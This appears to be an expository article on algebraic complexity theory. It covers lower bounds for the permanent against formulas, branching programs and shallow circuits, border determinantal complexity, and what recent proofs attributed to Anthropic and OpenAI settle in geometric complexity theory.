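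Outside characteristic 2, the permanent is therefore not in VF or VBP either. The lower bound also applies to shallow circuits, which have few layers of gates but let each gate add or multiply any number of inputs. A gate with k inputs can be replaced by k − 1 two-input gates, so the bound applies to the number of connections between gates.

### Earlier bounds for formulas and branching programs

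For decades, the best lower bound on the size of formulas computing the permanent was of order n³. Kyriakos Kalorkoti proved a bound of the same order for the determinant in 1985. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, from Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* raised the permanent's bound to order n⁴/log n before the November proofs. OpenAI's paper proves that, for n ≥ 32, any formula for the n × n permanent over the complex numbers contains at least n⁴/(128 log n) variables, counting repetitions.

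Both proofs refine Kalorkoti's method. Choose k entries of the matrix, no two of them in the same row or column, and sort the terms of the permanent by the chosen entries they contain. For the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (p, q, r) and (x, y, z) and the chosen entries a and q, this gives

$$\mathrm{per}=aq\cdot z+a\cdot ry+q\cdot cx+(bpz+brx+cpy).$$

The four coefficients z, ry, cx and bpz + brx + cpy are algebraically independent, which means they satisfy no polynomial equation with constant coefficients. In general there are $2^k$ coefficients, one for each subset of the $k$ chosen entries.

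Suppose the chosen entries occur t times in a formula. On the path from an occurrence to the output, a gate whose other input contains no chosen entry only adds to the current value u or multiplies it. A stretch of such gates therefore turns u into Au + B, where A and B depend only on the other entries. The stretches meet at no more than t − 1 gates. Two stretches enter each of these gates and one last stretch leads to the output, so there are at most 2t − 1 pairs (A, B), or 4t − 2 quantities. All the coefficients are polynomials in these quantities, so at most 4t − 2 coefficients can be independent.

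With k about 2 log n, there are at least n² coefficients, and the two papers show that on the order of n² of them are independent. The k chosen entries must therefore occur on the order of n² times. Most of the matrix splits into about n²/(2 log n) such groups, which gives a total of order n⁴/log n occurrences. The method cannot give a stronger bound, because a group of k entries has at most $2^k$ independent coefficients and also at most n².

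The determinant behaves differently. Let S be the part of the matrix outside the rows and columns of the chosen entries. By the block formula for determinants, the determinant of the whole matrix is

$$\det(S)\cdot\det(Y+M),$$

where Y is the diagonal matrix of the chosen entries and M is a k×k matrix that does not depend on them. All the coefficients are thus functions of only k² + 1 quantities. Summed over n²/k groups, this gives at most the order of n²k, which for k = n is Kalorkoti's n³.

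The November bound eventually exceeds all of these. If c were 1, it would overtake OpenAI's formula bound near n = 2⁵².

Prerona Chatterjee, Mrinal Kumar, Adrian She and Ben Lee Volk had proved that a branching program for $x_1^N+\dots+x_N^N$ needs on the order of N² vertices. This bound is optimal, since N parallel paths with N edges each compute the polynomial. For the permanent, the cubic bound on determinantal complexity implies that a branching program over the complex numbers has at least on the order of n³ vertices, which is only $N^{1.5}$ in terms of the N = n² matrix entries.

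### Why formulas do not get a larger bound

The November theorems do not show that the permanent needs far larger formulas than circuits, because the known conversion from circuits to formulas gives only an upper bound on formula size. One would still expect such a gap, since formulas are much more restricted than circuits.

The conversion starts from a theorem that Leslie Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff published in 1983. They showed how to rebuild a circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d so that every intermediate polynomial g is a sum

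$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{S} g_{i,1}\,g_{i,2}\,g_{i,3}\,g_{i,4}\,g_{i,5},$$

where S is polynomial in s and d. The factors are again intermediate polynomials, and each has at most half the degree of g. A formula cannot reuse them, so it has to compute all 5S factors separately. Halving the degree therefore multiplies the size by about 5S. After log d halvings only simple expressions remain, and the formula has size about $(5S)^{\log d}$.

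A polynomial-size circuit in VP can be converted to a formula of size $n^{O(\log n)}$. This bound also follows from the circuit's depth. Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog that every circuit in VP can be converted to depth $O((\log n)^2)$, and a tree of that depth with two inputs per gate has at most $2^{O((\log n)^2)} = n^{O(\log n)}$ leaves.

A formula bound for the permanent with an exponent that grows faster than log n would thus have proved VP ≠ VNP. But a superpolynomial circuit bound would give such a formula bound only if the conversion from circuits to formulas were close to optimal for the permanent, and nobody has shown that it is. The exponent in Anthropic's bound is $c(\log n)^{1/3}$, far below log n, so the permanent could still have formulas of size $n^{O(\log n)}$, as the determinant does.

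Improving circuit lower bounds by proving formula lower bounds has also become harder. A circuit of size $2^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ converts into a formula of size $2^{O((\log n)^{7/3})}$, so a formula lower bound would need an exponent that grows faster than $(\log n)^{7/3}$ to improve on Anthropic's theorem.

### The threshold at depth four

The same decomposition produces circuits of depth four, which are sums of products of sums of products. Given a polynomial f of degree d, we expand every factor of degree above some t until none is left. Each expansion multiplies the number of products by at most S. If the expanded factor has degree e, the largest new factor has degree at most e/2. The other four have total degree at least e/2, so one of them has degree at least e/8. Since e is above t, every expansion increases the number of factors with degree above t/8. The degrees in a product add up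 to d, so at most 8d/t expansions are possible.

The result is a sum of at most $S^{8d/t}$ products of polynomials of degree at most t. Each polynomial has n² variables and so at most about $n^{2t}$ terms, and we can write it out in full. Increasing t lowers the bound on the number of products but raises the bound on the number of terms. For a polynomial-size circuit, t = √d balances the two and gives a depth-four circuit of size $n^{O(\sqrt d)}$.

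Grouping the matrices in a long matrix product can greatly reduce the number of products we need to compute. One entry of the product of sixteen 10×10 matrices is a sum of 10¹⁵ products, one for each choice of the 15 indices between the matrices. If we group the matrices in fours, only three of these indices lie between the groups, so the entry is a sum of 1,000 products of four factors. Each factor is an entry of a product of four matrices and is itself a sum of 1,000 products. We need 220 such entries, so we compute about 221,000 products instead of 10¹⁵.

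*Raise the constant-depth arithmetic exponent* recounts how Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay discovered the reduction to depth four in 2008 and how Pascal Koiran and Sébastien Tavenas improved it. By the improved reduction, if the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, it would have depth-four circuits of size $n^{C\sqrt n}$ for some constant $C$. Any depth-four lower bound for the permanent with an exponent growing faster than $\sqrt n$ would therefore have proved VP ≠ VNP.

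Before 2026, researchers had come within a constant factor of this exponent. In 2014, Hervé Fournier, Nutan Limaye, Guillaume Malod and Srikanth Srinivasan proved a lower bound of $n^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$ for the product of d matrices of size n×n. The bound holds for homogeneous depth-four circuits, in which all terms of each intermediate polynomial have the same degree, provided that the lowest products have at most about √d factors. The reduction above produces circuits of this kind. Matrix products have polynomial-size branching programs, so the reduction applies to them too and gives a matching upper bound of $n^{O(\sqrt d)}$. A proof that crossed the threshold for the permanent would therefore have had to fail for matrix products.

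The November theorems do not imply a depth-four lower bound beyond the threshold because, as with formulas, the reduction gives only an upper bound on depth-four size. Using the reduction to improve Anthropic's circuit bound would now require a depth-four lower bound whose logarithm grows faster than $\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{7/6}$. The old threshold was $\sqrt n\,\log n$.

### Depth three

In 2013 Ankit Gupta, Pritish Kamath, Neeraj Kayal and Ramprasad Saptharishi showed how to convert a depth-four circuit of size $n^{O(\sqrt d)}$ over the complex numbers into a depth-three circuit (a sum of products of affine expressions), also of size $n^{O(\sqrt d)}$.

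Their first step replaces products with powers. By the earlier identity for 24xyz, a product of three factors can be written with four cubes, and a product of k factors needs $2^{k-1}$ powers. Since k is only about √d here, this number is small enough. This leaves expressions of the form $(u_1+\dots+u_r)^b$, where each $u_i$ is a constant times a power of a linear expression $\ell_i$.

The second step removes the inner sum by means of the exponential function. In

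$$e^{z(u_1+\dots+u_r)}=e^{zu_1}\cdots e^{zu_r},$$

the coefficient of $z^b$ on the left is $(u_1+\dots+u_r)^b/b!$. On the right, we can cut off each exponential series after $z^b$ without changing this coefficient. The right side is then a polynomial of degree at most rb in z, and we can recover its coefficients from its values at rb + 1 different numbers z. So $(u_1+\dots+u_r)^b$ is a combination of rb + 1 products. Every factor in them is a polynomial in a single $\ell_i$, which splits over the complex numbers into factors of the form $\ell_i$ minus a constant, up to a constant multiple.

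The threshold for depth three is therefore the same as for depth four. The determinant also has depth-three circuits of size $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$, but circuits this small must use products of far more than n factors. The order-k derivatives of a product of n linear expressions are linear combinations of the $\binom nk$ products of n − k of those expressions. The order-k derivatives of the permanent or the determinant span a space of dimension $\binom nk^2$, so writing either polynomial as a sum of products of n linear expressions takes at least $\binom nk$ products, which is 155,117,520 for n = 30 and k = 15. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved this exponential bound in the 1990s. Ryser's formula for the permanent uses 2ⁿ such products, so it is within a factor of order √n of the optimum in this model.

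Two families in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 concern shallow circuits. Family 112, "Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits", is probably about Boolean circuits of AND and OR gates, for which the known depth-three lower bounds for explicit functions of n bits had long been no better than 2 to the power of a constant times √n. It cannot contain a lower bound beyond the threshold for a VNP polynomial over the complex numbers, since that would have proved Valiant's conjecture a month before the 2026 proofs.

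Family 135 gives lower bounds for homogeneous depth-five circuits that compute a product of many matrices. Like the depth-four bound of Fournier and colleagues, these bounds show that shallow circuits are weaker than branching programs, but they cannot by themselves separate the permanent from the determinant.

### Models in which older bounds are larger

In several restricted models, earlier lower bounds for the permanent exceed the November bound by a wide margin.

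| Model | Restriction | Older bound for the n×n permanent | Does it hold for the determinant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone circuits | no negative constants | $n(2^{n-1}-1)$ multiplications | the model cannot compute it |
| Noncommutative branching programs | xy and yx count as different | $2^n$ vertices | yes |
| Homogeneous depth-three circuits | products of n linear expressions | $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$ products | yes |
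| Homogeneous depth-four circuits | lowest products have at most about √n factors | $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ | yes |
| Multilinear formulas | no variable is ever squared | $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ | yes |

Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved the monotone bound in 1982. The row-by-row calculation behind Grenet's construction meets it exactly, without subtraction, using k multiplications for every set of k ≥ 2 columns, or $n(2^{n-1}-1)$ in total. This is 9 for n = 3 and about 16 billion for n = 30.

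A monotone circuit cannot compute the determinant because it cannot produce negative coefficients. Monotone circuits can also need exponential size for polynomials that have no negative coefficients and are easy for general circuits. Jerrum and Snir proved this for the polynomial that sums over all directed spanning trees with a fixed root, which equals a small determinant by a classical theorem. Their lower bound for the permanent therefore reflects the lack of subtraction as well as the difficulty of the permanent.

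Nisan's noncommutative bound of 1991 is also exact. With the factors of every term ordered by row, the coefficients can be arranged in a matrix whose rows stand for the first k factors and whose columns stand for the remaining ones. An entry is nonzero only if the two parts together use every column of the original matrix exactly once, so the coefficient matrix splits into one block for each set of k columns. Each block has rank 1 for both the permanent and the determinant, so the whole matrix has rank $\binom nk$. A branching program needs at least this many vertices at distance k from its source. Summed over all k, this gives 2ⁿ vertices (1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 for n = 3), exactly as many as in the row-by-row calculation.

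The November bound also applies to noncommutative circuits, to which Nisan's argument does not extend. If we let the variables of a noncommutative circuit for the permanent commute, we get an ordinary circuit of the same size for the permanent. In 2010 Vikraman Arvind and Srinivasan proved that polynomial-size noncommutative circuits for the determinant would yield polynomial-size noncommutative circuits for the permanent. Outside characteristic 2, the noncommutative determinant therefore has no polynomial-size circuits either, unlike the ordinary determinant.

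Ran Raz proved the bound for multilinear formulas in 2004. His proof splits the variables at random into two halves and forms a matrix of coefficients, with monomials in one half as rows and monomials in the other as columns. For a small multilinear formula, this matrix very probably has low rank. Raz then showed that substitutions can turn both the permanent and the determinant into polynomials of high rank. The exponent in his bound, of order log n, is at the threshold for general formulas, but the bound covers only formulas whose intermediate results are multilinear.

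### Constant depth without other restrictions

For circuits of constant depth with no other restriction, the November theorems have changed the ranking. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial bounds for such circuits in characteristic 0 in 2021. The product depth Δ of a circuit is the largest number of multiplication gates on a path from an input to the output, so circuits of depth three have Δ = 1 and circuits of depth four have Δ = 2. For a product of d matrices of size n×n, the bound in its improved form by Bhargav, Dutta and Saxena is

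$$n^{\Omega\left(d^{\,1/2.618^{\Delta}}\right)}.$$

Forbes (2025), in *Low-depth algebraic circuit lower bounds over any field*, extended bounds of this strength to every field.

These bounds hold only for d at most of order log n/log log n. A product of so few matrices is a projection of a permanent of size about dn, so the bound carries over to the permanent, but its exponent grows very slowly with n. For Δ = 2 the exponent is of order $(\log n)^{0.15}$, compared with $(\log n)^{1/3}$ in Anthropic's theorem and $(\log n)^{1/4}$ in OpenAI's, so the two November bounds are larger for the permanent when Δ ≥ 2. The older bound is larger only at depth three, where its exponent is of order at least $(\log n)^{0.38}$, up to powers of log log n.

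Unlike the newer results, the older one also applies to the determinant, and so shows that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth cannot compute everything that polynomial-size branching programs can. Bhargav and colleagues also showed that their method cannot prove a much stronger lower bound. They constructed shallow circuits only slightly larger than their bound for which the quantity used in the proof is already as large as possible.

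### Are VF, VBP and VP different?

The November theorems prove that the last of the inclusions VF ⊆ VBP ⊆ VP ⊆ VNP is strict. As of early December 2026, apparently no one has separated any two of VF, VBP and VP. The permanent cannot separate them because it lies outside all three.

Separating VF from VBP requires a superpolynomial formula lower bound for the determinant, and Kalorkoti's bound is only cubic. Separating VBP from VP requires a polynomial that has polynomial-size circuits but no polynomial-size branching programs. The sum $x_1^N+\dots+x_N^N$ needs larger branching programs than circuits, but the gap is only polynomial. A circuit computes it in about N log N steps by repeated squaring, while a branching program needs on the order of N² vertices.

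Some restricted versions of formulas and branching programs are known to differ in power. In 2012 Zeev Dvir, Guillaume Malod, Sylvain Perifel and Amir Yehudayoff constructed polynomials that have small multilinear branching programs but no polynomial-size multilinear formulas.

Without commutativity, Nisan's method separates branching programs from circuits. Let $p_k$ be the sum of all palindromes of length 2k in the letters x and y. A circuit can build it from the inside out, starting from $p_0=1$ and using

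$$p_k=x\,p_{k-1}\,x+y\,p_{k-1}\,y,$$

which takes five steps for each k. In a branching program, the first half of the word determines the second, so the matrix of coefficients for words cut in the middle has exactly one 1 in every row and column and rank $2^k$. For k = 20, the circuit has 100 steps and the program more than a million vertices. The separation disappears when the variables commute, because $p_k$ then becomes (x² + y²)ᵏ, which has a branching program with 3k + 1 vertices.

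## What do the proofs settle and leave open in geometric complexity theory?

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began geometric complexity theory in 2001 as a research programme to attack P versus NP. It uses algebraic geometry and representation theory, which studies how groups of symmetries act on vector spaces. Lance Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity that the programme first concentrated on separating the permanent from the determinant. The November papers separated the two without geometric complexity theory, "taking a more direct route to the desired lower bound", as Aaronson puts it.

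The proofs' lower bounds also hold for approximating circuits, so they settle Mulmuley and Sohoni's own version of the conjecture, which covers limits of determinants. The proofs do not show whether the obstructions sought in the programme exist, or whether approximating some polynomials takes much smaller circuits than computing them exactly.

### Orbit closures and padding

The determinant of an m×m matrix is a polynomial in m² variables. Its orbit consists of the polynomials obtained from it by invertible substitutions that replace each variable with a linear expression in the same variables. The orbit closure also includes the limits of these polynomials, where a sequence of polynomials converges if every coefficient does. Every non-invertible substitution is a limit of invertible ones, so the closure contains the determinant of every m×m matrix of linear expressions in these variables.

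All terms of a polynomial in the closure have degree m, but the n×n permanent has degree n, which is usually much smaller. Mulmuley and Sohoni therefore pad the permanent by multiplying it by a power of an extra variable ℓ to get $\ell^{m-n}\,\mathrm{per}_n$. For example, Grenet's 7×7 matrix for the 3×3 permanent has six 1s on its diagonal. If we replace them with ℓ, the determinant becomes ℓ⁴·per₃, because each cycle through the start misses four of the sets, and the loops at those sets contribute ℓ⁴. This padded permanent therefore lies in the orbit closure of the 7×7 determinant.

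The border determinantal complexity of a polynomial is the smallest m for which the polynomial is a limit of determinants of m×m matrices with affine entries. For m > n, the n×n permanent has border determinantal complexity at most m exactly when the padded permanent $\ell^{m-n}\,\mathrm{per}_n$ lies in the orbit closure of the m×m determinant. Multiplying the constant term of each matrix entry by ℓ turns a limit for the permanent into one for the padded permanent, and setting ℓ to 1 reverses this. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that the border determinantal complexity of the permanent grows superpolynomially in n.

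The orbit closure has a much lower dimension than the space of polynomials that contains it. A polynomial of degree 7 in 49 variables can have 202,927,725 coefficients, while the orbit closure of the 7×7 determinant has dimension 2,305. But nobody can write down all the equations that define the orbit closure, so Mulmuley and Sohoni looked for a simpler way to prove that a polynomial lies outside it.

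### What an obstruction is

The quadratic polynomials ax² + bxy + cy² over the complex numbers illustrate the method. The orbit closure of x² consists of the squares (px + qy)². The orbit closure of xy contains every such polynomial, because each factors into two linear expressions.

The functions of degree 2 in the coefficients a, b and c form a six-dimensional space. A linear substitution for x and y changes the coefficients, so it acts on this space. The space splits into two parts, and every substitution maps each part to itself. One part is one-dimensional and consists of the multiples of the discriminant b² − 4ac, and the other is five-dimensional and has the basis a², ab, b² + 2ac, bc and c². Neither part splits further, so each is called an irreducible representation.

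On the squares, the discriminant is 0 everywhere, so only the five-dimensional representation remains. On the orbit closure of xy, both remain. If xy were in the orbit closure of x², its own orbit closure would lie within the squares. Restricting functions to a smaller set can lose representations but never add any. Since the one-dimensional representation occurs once for xy and not at all for x², xy is not in the orbit closure of x².

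*Plethysm is in #BQP* (2026) explains that the method compares how often each irreducible representation occurs among the functions on the orbit closures of the padded permanent and the determinant. A representation that occurs more often for the padded permanent is called a multiplicity obstruction, and it proves that the padded permanent lies outside the determinant's orbit closure. If the representation does not occur for the determinant at all, it is also an occurrence obstruction.

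The method compares two numbers instead of searching for an equation, and the symmetries of the two polynomials help to find these numbers. Up to a constant factor, the determinant is the only polynomial of its degree with its symmetries, and the same is true of the permanent. The symmetries determine how often each representation occurs among the functions on the orbit. Passing to the closure can only lower this number, but it is hard to determine by how much.

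Plethysm and Kronecker coefficients both provide upper bounds. A plethysm coefficient is the number of times a representation occurs among all functions of a given degree in the coefficients of a polynomial. A Kronecker coefficient is the number of times an irreducible representation of a permutation group occurs in the product of two others.

### A limit of 3×3 determinants that is harder to compute exactly

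Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture would be the same as Valiant's if limits of m×m determinants were always m×m determinants themselves, but this already fails for m = 3. Let S be a symmetric 3×3 matrix with six independent entries $s_{i,j}$, let x be a column of three further variables, and consider the cubic polynomial

$$f=x^{\mathsf T}Sx=\sum_{i,j}s_{i,j}x_ix_j .$$

*Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity* uses it as its smallest example. Let A be the 3×3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, the entries $-x_3$, $x_2$ and $-x_1$ above it (read row by row), and the negatives of these entries in the mirrored positions below it. Then

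$$\det(A+tS)=t\,f+t^3\det S .$$

For example, if x = (1, 0, 0) and S is the identity matrix, then f is 1 and the determinant is t + t³. Dividing one row of A + tS by t divides the determinant by t. This gives f + t² det S, which converges to f as t goes to 0. So the border determinantal complexity of f is 3.

No 3×3 matrix of affine expressions has determinant f. If one did, we could drop its constants and the determinant would still be f, since f has only terms of degree 3. No linear change of variables can express f in fewer than nine variables, so the nine entries would be linearly independent, and f would be the 3×3 determinant in other coordinates. This is impossible because the singular points of the two polynomials form sets of different dimensions. For the determinant, they are the matrices of rank at most 1, a set of dimension 5. The derivatives of f with respect to the $s_{i,j}$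 are the products $x_ix_j$, up to a factor of 2, so the singular points of f are those with x = 0, a set of dimension 6.

An argument about degrees shows that an exact representation needs size at least 5. Suppose f = det M for an m×m matrix M. On the zero set of f, the matrix of signed (m−1)×(m−1) subdeterminants of M factors as uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of polynomials and Mu = 0. If all entries of u had degree at most 1, the entries of Mu would have degree at most 2. A polynomial of degree at most 2 that is 0 wherever the irreducible cubic f is 0 must be 0 everywhere, so Mu would be 0 everywhere and M would be singular everywhere. Hence some entry of u has degree at least 2. The same holds for v, so some subdeterminant has degree at least 4. Its degree is at most m − 1, so m ≥ 5.

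The hard part of the proof is showing that u and v always exist. In the other direction, a branching program whose paths have edges labelled $x_i$, $s_{i,j}$ and $x_j$ has eight vertices and gives a determinant of size 7.

The same paper constructs, for every n ≥ 10, an explicit polynomial of degree n that is a limit of n×n determinants but can be written exactly only as a determinant of size at least 2n − 1. Nobody knows whether the exact size can grow faster than linearly in the border size, which is the size needed when limits are allowed. A factor-of-2 gap does not matter for Valiant's conjecture, but a superpolynomial gap would.

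### Why a border bound was necessary

The closure of VBP consists of the families with polynomial border determinantal complexity, and the closure of VP consists of those that polynomial-size circuits can approximate. If the November papers had covered only exact computation, they would have shown that the permanent is outside VBP, but it could still be in the closure of VBP if the closure is larger than VBP. The same would be true of VP. Mulmuley has conjectured that the closure of VP is larger than VP, so an exact bound would have left a real gap in a proof of the programme's conjecture.

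Both papers close this gap with their bounds for approximating circuits. The earlier conversion with Berkowitz's algorithm also works when the matrix entries depend on a parameter ε, and it then turns a limit of determinants into an approximating circuit. The border determinantal complexity of the permanent therefore has the same superpolynomial lower bounds as the exact one, with exponent 4/3 from Anthropic's theorem and 5/4 from OpenAI's. Over the complex numbers, this proves Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture that, for every fixed k, the padded permanent lies outside the orbit closure of the determinant of size $n^k$ once n is large enough. OpenAI's Lean proof covers only exact circuits, so this consequence of OpenAI's theorem depends on the part of the paper that Lean has not checked.

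### Do limits add power?

The border bounds show that the closure of VP does not contain VNP. They do not show whether VBP or VP equals its closure, because the permanent lies outside both classes and both closures. Whether VNP contains the closure of VP is apparently still open.

The 3×3 example shows when a limit saves little. There f is the coefficient of t in a polynomial of low degree, and two values of t are enough to isolate it. Setting t to 1 gives f + det S, and setting it to 2 gives 2f + 8 det S, so

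$$6f=8\det(A+S)-\det(A+2S).$$

If approximating circuits needed only polynomially high powers of their parameter, similar formulas would convert them into exact circuits with only a polynomial increase in size. But a circuit with s steps can raise the parameter to the power $2^s$ by repeated squaring, and isolating one coefficient may then take exponentially many values of the parameter. The general bounds on the necessary powers are exponential.

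In restricted models, limits can add a great deal of power. Mrinal Kumar found a striking example. Over the complex numbers, every homogeneous polynomial P of degree d is a sum of powers $\ell_1^d+\dots+\ell_r^d$ of linear expressions. Therefore

$$P=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{d}}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{r}\big(1+\varepsilon^d\ell_i^{\,d}\big)-1\Big).$$

Each factor $1+\varepsilon^d\ell_i^d$ splits into d affine expressions, so P is a limit of sums of just two products of affine expressions.

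Exact sums of two products are much weaker and cannot even express $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$. Apart from degenerate cases that are easy to exclude, setting one factor of each product to 0 gives a flat space of dimension at least 4 on which the sum vanishes. But $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$ vanishes on no flat space of dimension above 3. Kumar's construction does not contradict the November theorems, because for the permanent it uses products with exponentially many factors.

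Branching programs with at most two vertices at each distance from the source are another example. Eric Allender and Fengming Wang showed that some polynomials have no such program of any length. But Karl Bringmann, Christian Ikenmeyer and Jeroen Zuiddam proved in 2018 that, outside characteristic 2, limits of such programs can simulate every formula with only a polynomial increase in size.

In November, Guttenberg, Lhote and colleagues (2026) proved a separation for larger widths in *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity*. Their result concerns homogeneous branching programs, whose edges carry linear expressions without constant terms. Given a width w ≥ 2, a degree d ≥ 3 and at least 2w + 7 variables, they construct a polynomial that no such program of width w computes, but that is a limit of polynomials these programs do compute. GPT-6 Astra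 suggested the polynomial. The result does not separate VBP from its closure, because a slightly wider program might compute the polynomial exactly.

Guttenberg and colleagues also compare the permanent with the determinant. For every n ≥ 3, they choose a finite set of linear substitutions and allow only products of these and limits of such products. They show that the permanent's closure under these substitutions is not contained in the determinant's. Both polynomials have the same size n, so the result does not show how large a determinant is needed for the permanent.

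### The bounds that geometry gave

Sheshadri notes that Landsberg, Manivel and Ressayre used dual varieties to prove their bound of n²/2 for limits of determinants. The dual variety of a polynomial consists of the hyperplanes tangent to its zero set. For the m×m determinant, these hyperplanes correspond to the matrices of rank 1, which form a family of dimension only 2m − 1. The permanent's tangent hyperplanes form a family of much higher dimension, and the family for a limit of m×m determinants cannot have a higher dimension than the determinant's.

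This bound also follows from Mignon and Ressayre's Hessian argument. If determinants $f_\varepsilon$ of size m converge to the permanent, every zero P of the permanent is a limit of zeros $P_\varepsilon$ of $f_\varepsilon$. The Hessian of $f_\varepsilon$ at $P_\varepsilon$ has rank at most 2m, so its limit, the permanent's Hessian at P, also has rank at most 2m. At a suitable P, the permanent's Hessian has rank n², so m is at least n²/2. These proofs and the proof of OpenAI's cubic bound all use geometry, but none compares multiplicities of representations.

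### Why occurrence obstructions are not enough

Mulmuley and Sohoni originally hoped to prove their conjecture using occurrence obstructions. These are easier to find than multiplicity obstructions, because one only has to show that a multiplicity is zero for the determinant and positive for the permanent.

In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that if m is at least n²⁵, every irreducible representation that occurs for the padded permanent $\ell^{m-n}\,\mathrm{per}_n$ also occurs for the m×m determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore cannot prove any lower bound above n²⁵, let alone a superpolynomial one.

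The reason is the padding. Each irreducible representation has a diagram of boxes arranged in rows, with no row longer than the one above it. The representations that occur in the functions of degree d in the coefficients of a polynomial of degree m have diagrams with dm boxes. For example, the discriminant has two rows of two boxes, and the five-dimensional representation above has one row of four. For the padded permanent, the factor $\ell^{m-n}$ forces at least d(m − n) of the dm boxes into the first row.

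But the determinant's orbit closure contains many padded polynomials as well, such as

$$\ell^{\,m-k}\,(y_1^k+\dots+y_r^k)\qquad\text{for } m\ge rk,$$

because r parallel paths of k edges form a branching program for the sum of powers. Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova used such polynomials to show that all the diagrams in question also occur for the determinant.

Before the November theorems, it was possible that there were no occurrence obstructions at m = n²⁵ simply because the padded permanent was in the closure. The border bound rules this out for large n. With the illustrative value c = 1, the bound exceeds n²⁵ once log n exceeds a million. Beyond that point, the padded permanent at m = n²⁵ is outside the closure, but no occurrence obstruction can prove this.

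Researchers responded by removing the padding. Ikenmeyer (2022), in *Multiplicities in GCT*, states Valiant's conjecture using homogeneous branching programs instead of determinants. Every path in a program for the n×n permanent then has n edges, so the two polynomials being compared have the same degree, and the width of the program replaces the size of the determinant. For a closely related formulation, Fulvio Gesmundo, Ikenmeyer and Panova had already proved in 2017 that the occurrence obstructions one can derive from the symmetry group alone cannot give even a superlinear lower bound for the permanent.

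### Multiplicity obstructions

The number of times a representation occurs, called its multiplicity, gives more information than whether it occurs at all. In 2019 Julian Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova found the first cases in which multiplicities separate two sets of polynomials even though occurrences provably cannot. They compared products of linear expressions with limits of short sums of powers, which are much simpler than the permanent and the determinant.

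Grochow and Urisman (2026) tested the method on finite graphs in *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism*. In this setting, the orbit of a graph consists of all its relabelings. They proved that multiplicities distinguish two graphs with the same number of vertices exactly when the graphs' symmetry groups contain different numbers of permutations of some cycle type.

Two graphs on six vertices show that the multiplicities of irreducible representations can distinguish objects even when the same representations occur for both. One graph is a tree in which arms of length 1, 2 and 2 meet at a central vertex, and its only nontrivial symmetry swaps the two longer arms. The other graph has no nontrivial symmetry. All eleven irreducible representations of the group of permutations of six objects occur for both graphs, but one five-dimensional representation occurs five times for the graph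 without symmetry and only three times for the tree.

Multiplicities can also fail to distinguish a graph from its complement, which has an edge exactly where the graph has none and therefore has the same symmetries. The tree has five edges and its complement has ten, so the polynomial "number of edges minus 5" distinguishes them, but every representation occurs equally often for both. Grochow and Urisman also study separating modules, which are spaces of polynomials, closed under relabeling, that all vanish on one graph but not all on the other. The multiples of "number of edges minus 5" form such a module.

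The November theorems imply that separating modules exist for every fixed k and large n when the determinant has size $n^k$. They place the padded permanent outside the determinant's orbit closure, so some polynomial in the coefficients vanishes on the closure but not at the padded permanent. The images of that polynomial under linear substitutions span a separating module. Multiplicity obstructions may still not exist. The graph example suggests this possibility but doesn't prove it, because the permanent and the determinant have different symmetries, unlike a graph and its complement.

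### Saxl's and Foulkes' conjectures

Two of OpenAI's results from the autumn concern the coefficients in these multiplicity calculations. The *OpenAI Math Collection* groups them under representation theory with the label "GCT-adjacent".

One of them proves Saxl's conjecture about permutation groups. Jan Saxl conjectured that if an irreducible representation's diagram is a staircase with rows of k, k − 1, …, 1 boxes, its product with itself contains every irreducible representation of the group. For k = 2, the group permutes three objects, and the staircase representation has dimension 2. Its product with itself has dimension 4 and contains all three irreducible representations, which have dimensions 1, 1 and 2.

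In other words, the Kronecker coefficients of a staircase with itself are all positive. Kronecker coefficients also limit how often a representation occurs for the m×m determinant, but there the two diagrams are rectangles with m rows of length d. A staircase with more than one row is never a rectangle, so the theorem does not apply directly to the determinant. Positivity would also help little there, because an obstruction is a representation that occurs rarely for the determinant, and a large upper bound on its multiplicity cannot show that it is rare.

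The other result concerns a conjecture that Herbert Foulkes made in 1950. Foulkes conjectured that if a ≤ b, every irreducible representation occurs at least as often among the functions of degree b in the coefficients of polynomials of degree a as among the functions of degree a in the coefficients of polynomials of degree b.

For a = 2, b = 3 and polynomials in three variables, the first space has dimension 56 and the second has dimension 55. The additional function is the determinant of the symmetric 3×3 matrix of a quadratic polynomial. This determinant is 0 exactly when the polynomial is a product of two linear expressions, so it is also an obstruction. It proves that x² + y² + z² is not in the orbit closure of xy.

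Earlier work had covered the cases up to a = 5, and OpenAI's result concerns the next case, sixth powers. Foulkes' conjecture is closer to the programme than Saxl's, because it compares multiplicities and because such functions describe the orbit closure of the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$. This orbit closure lies inside the determinant's, since setting the off-diagonal entries to 0 turns the determinant into the product. But Foulkes' conjecture does not involve the permanent, and proving every case would not by itself yield an obstruction.

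### What is left of the programme

The proofs settle the first target of geometric complexity theory (GCT), including the border version, which a lower bound for exact computation alone would have left for the programme to prove. Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog, "What this means for GCT in the future I could not say."

A similar result followed a day later for matrix multiplication, the programme's other main test problem. Its border rank is the number of multiplications needed to approximate the product of two n×n matrices. In 2013 Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer used occurrence obstructions to prove that the border rank is at least $\tfrac32n^2-2$, which showed that the method can yield lower bounds.

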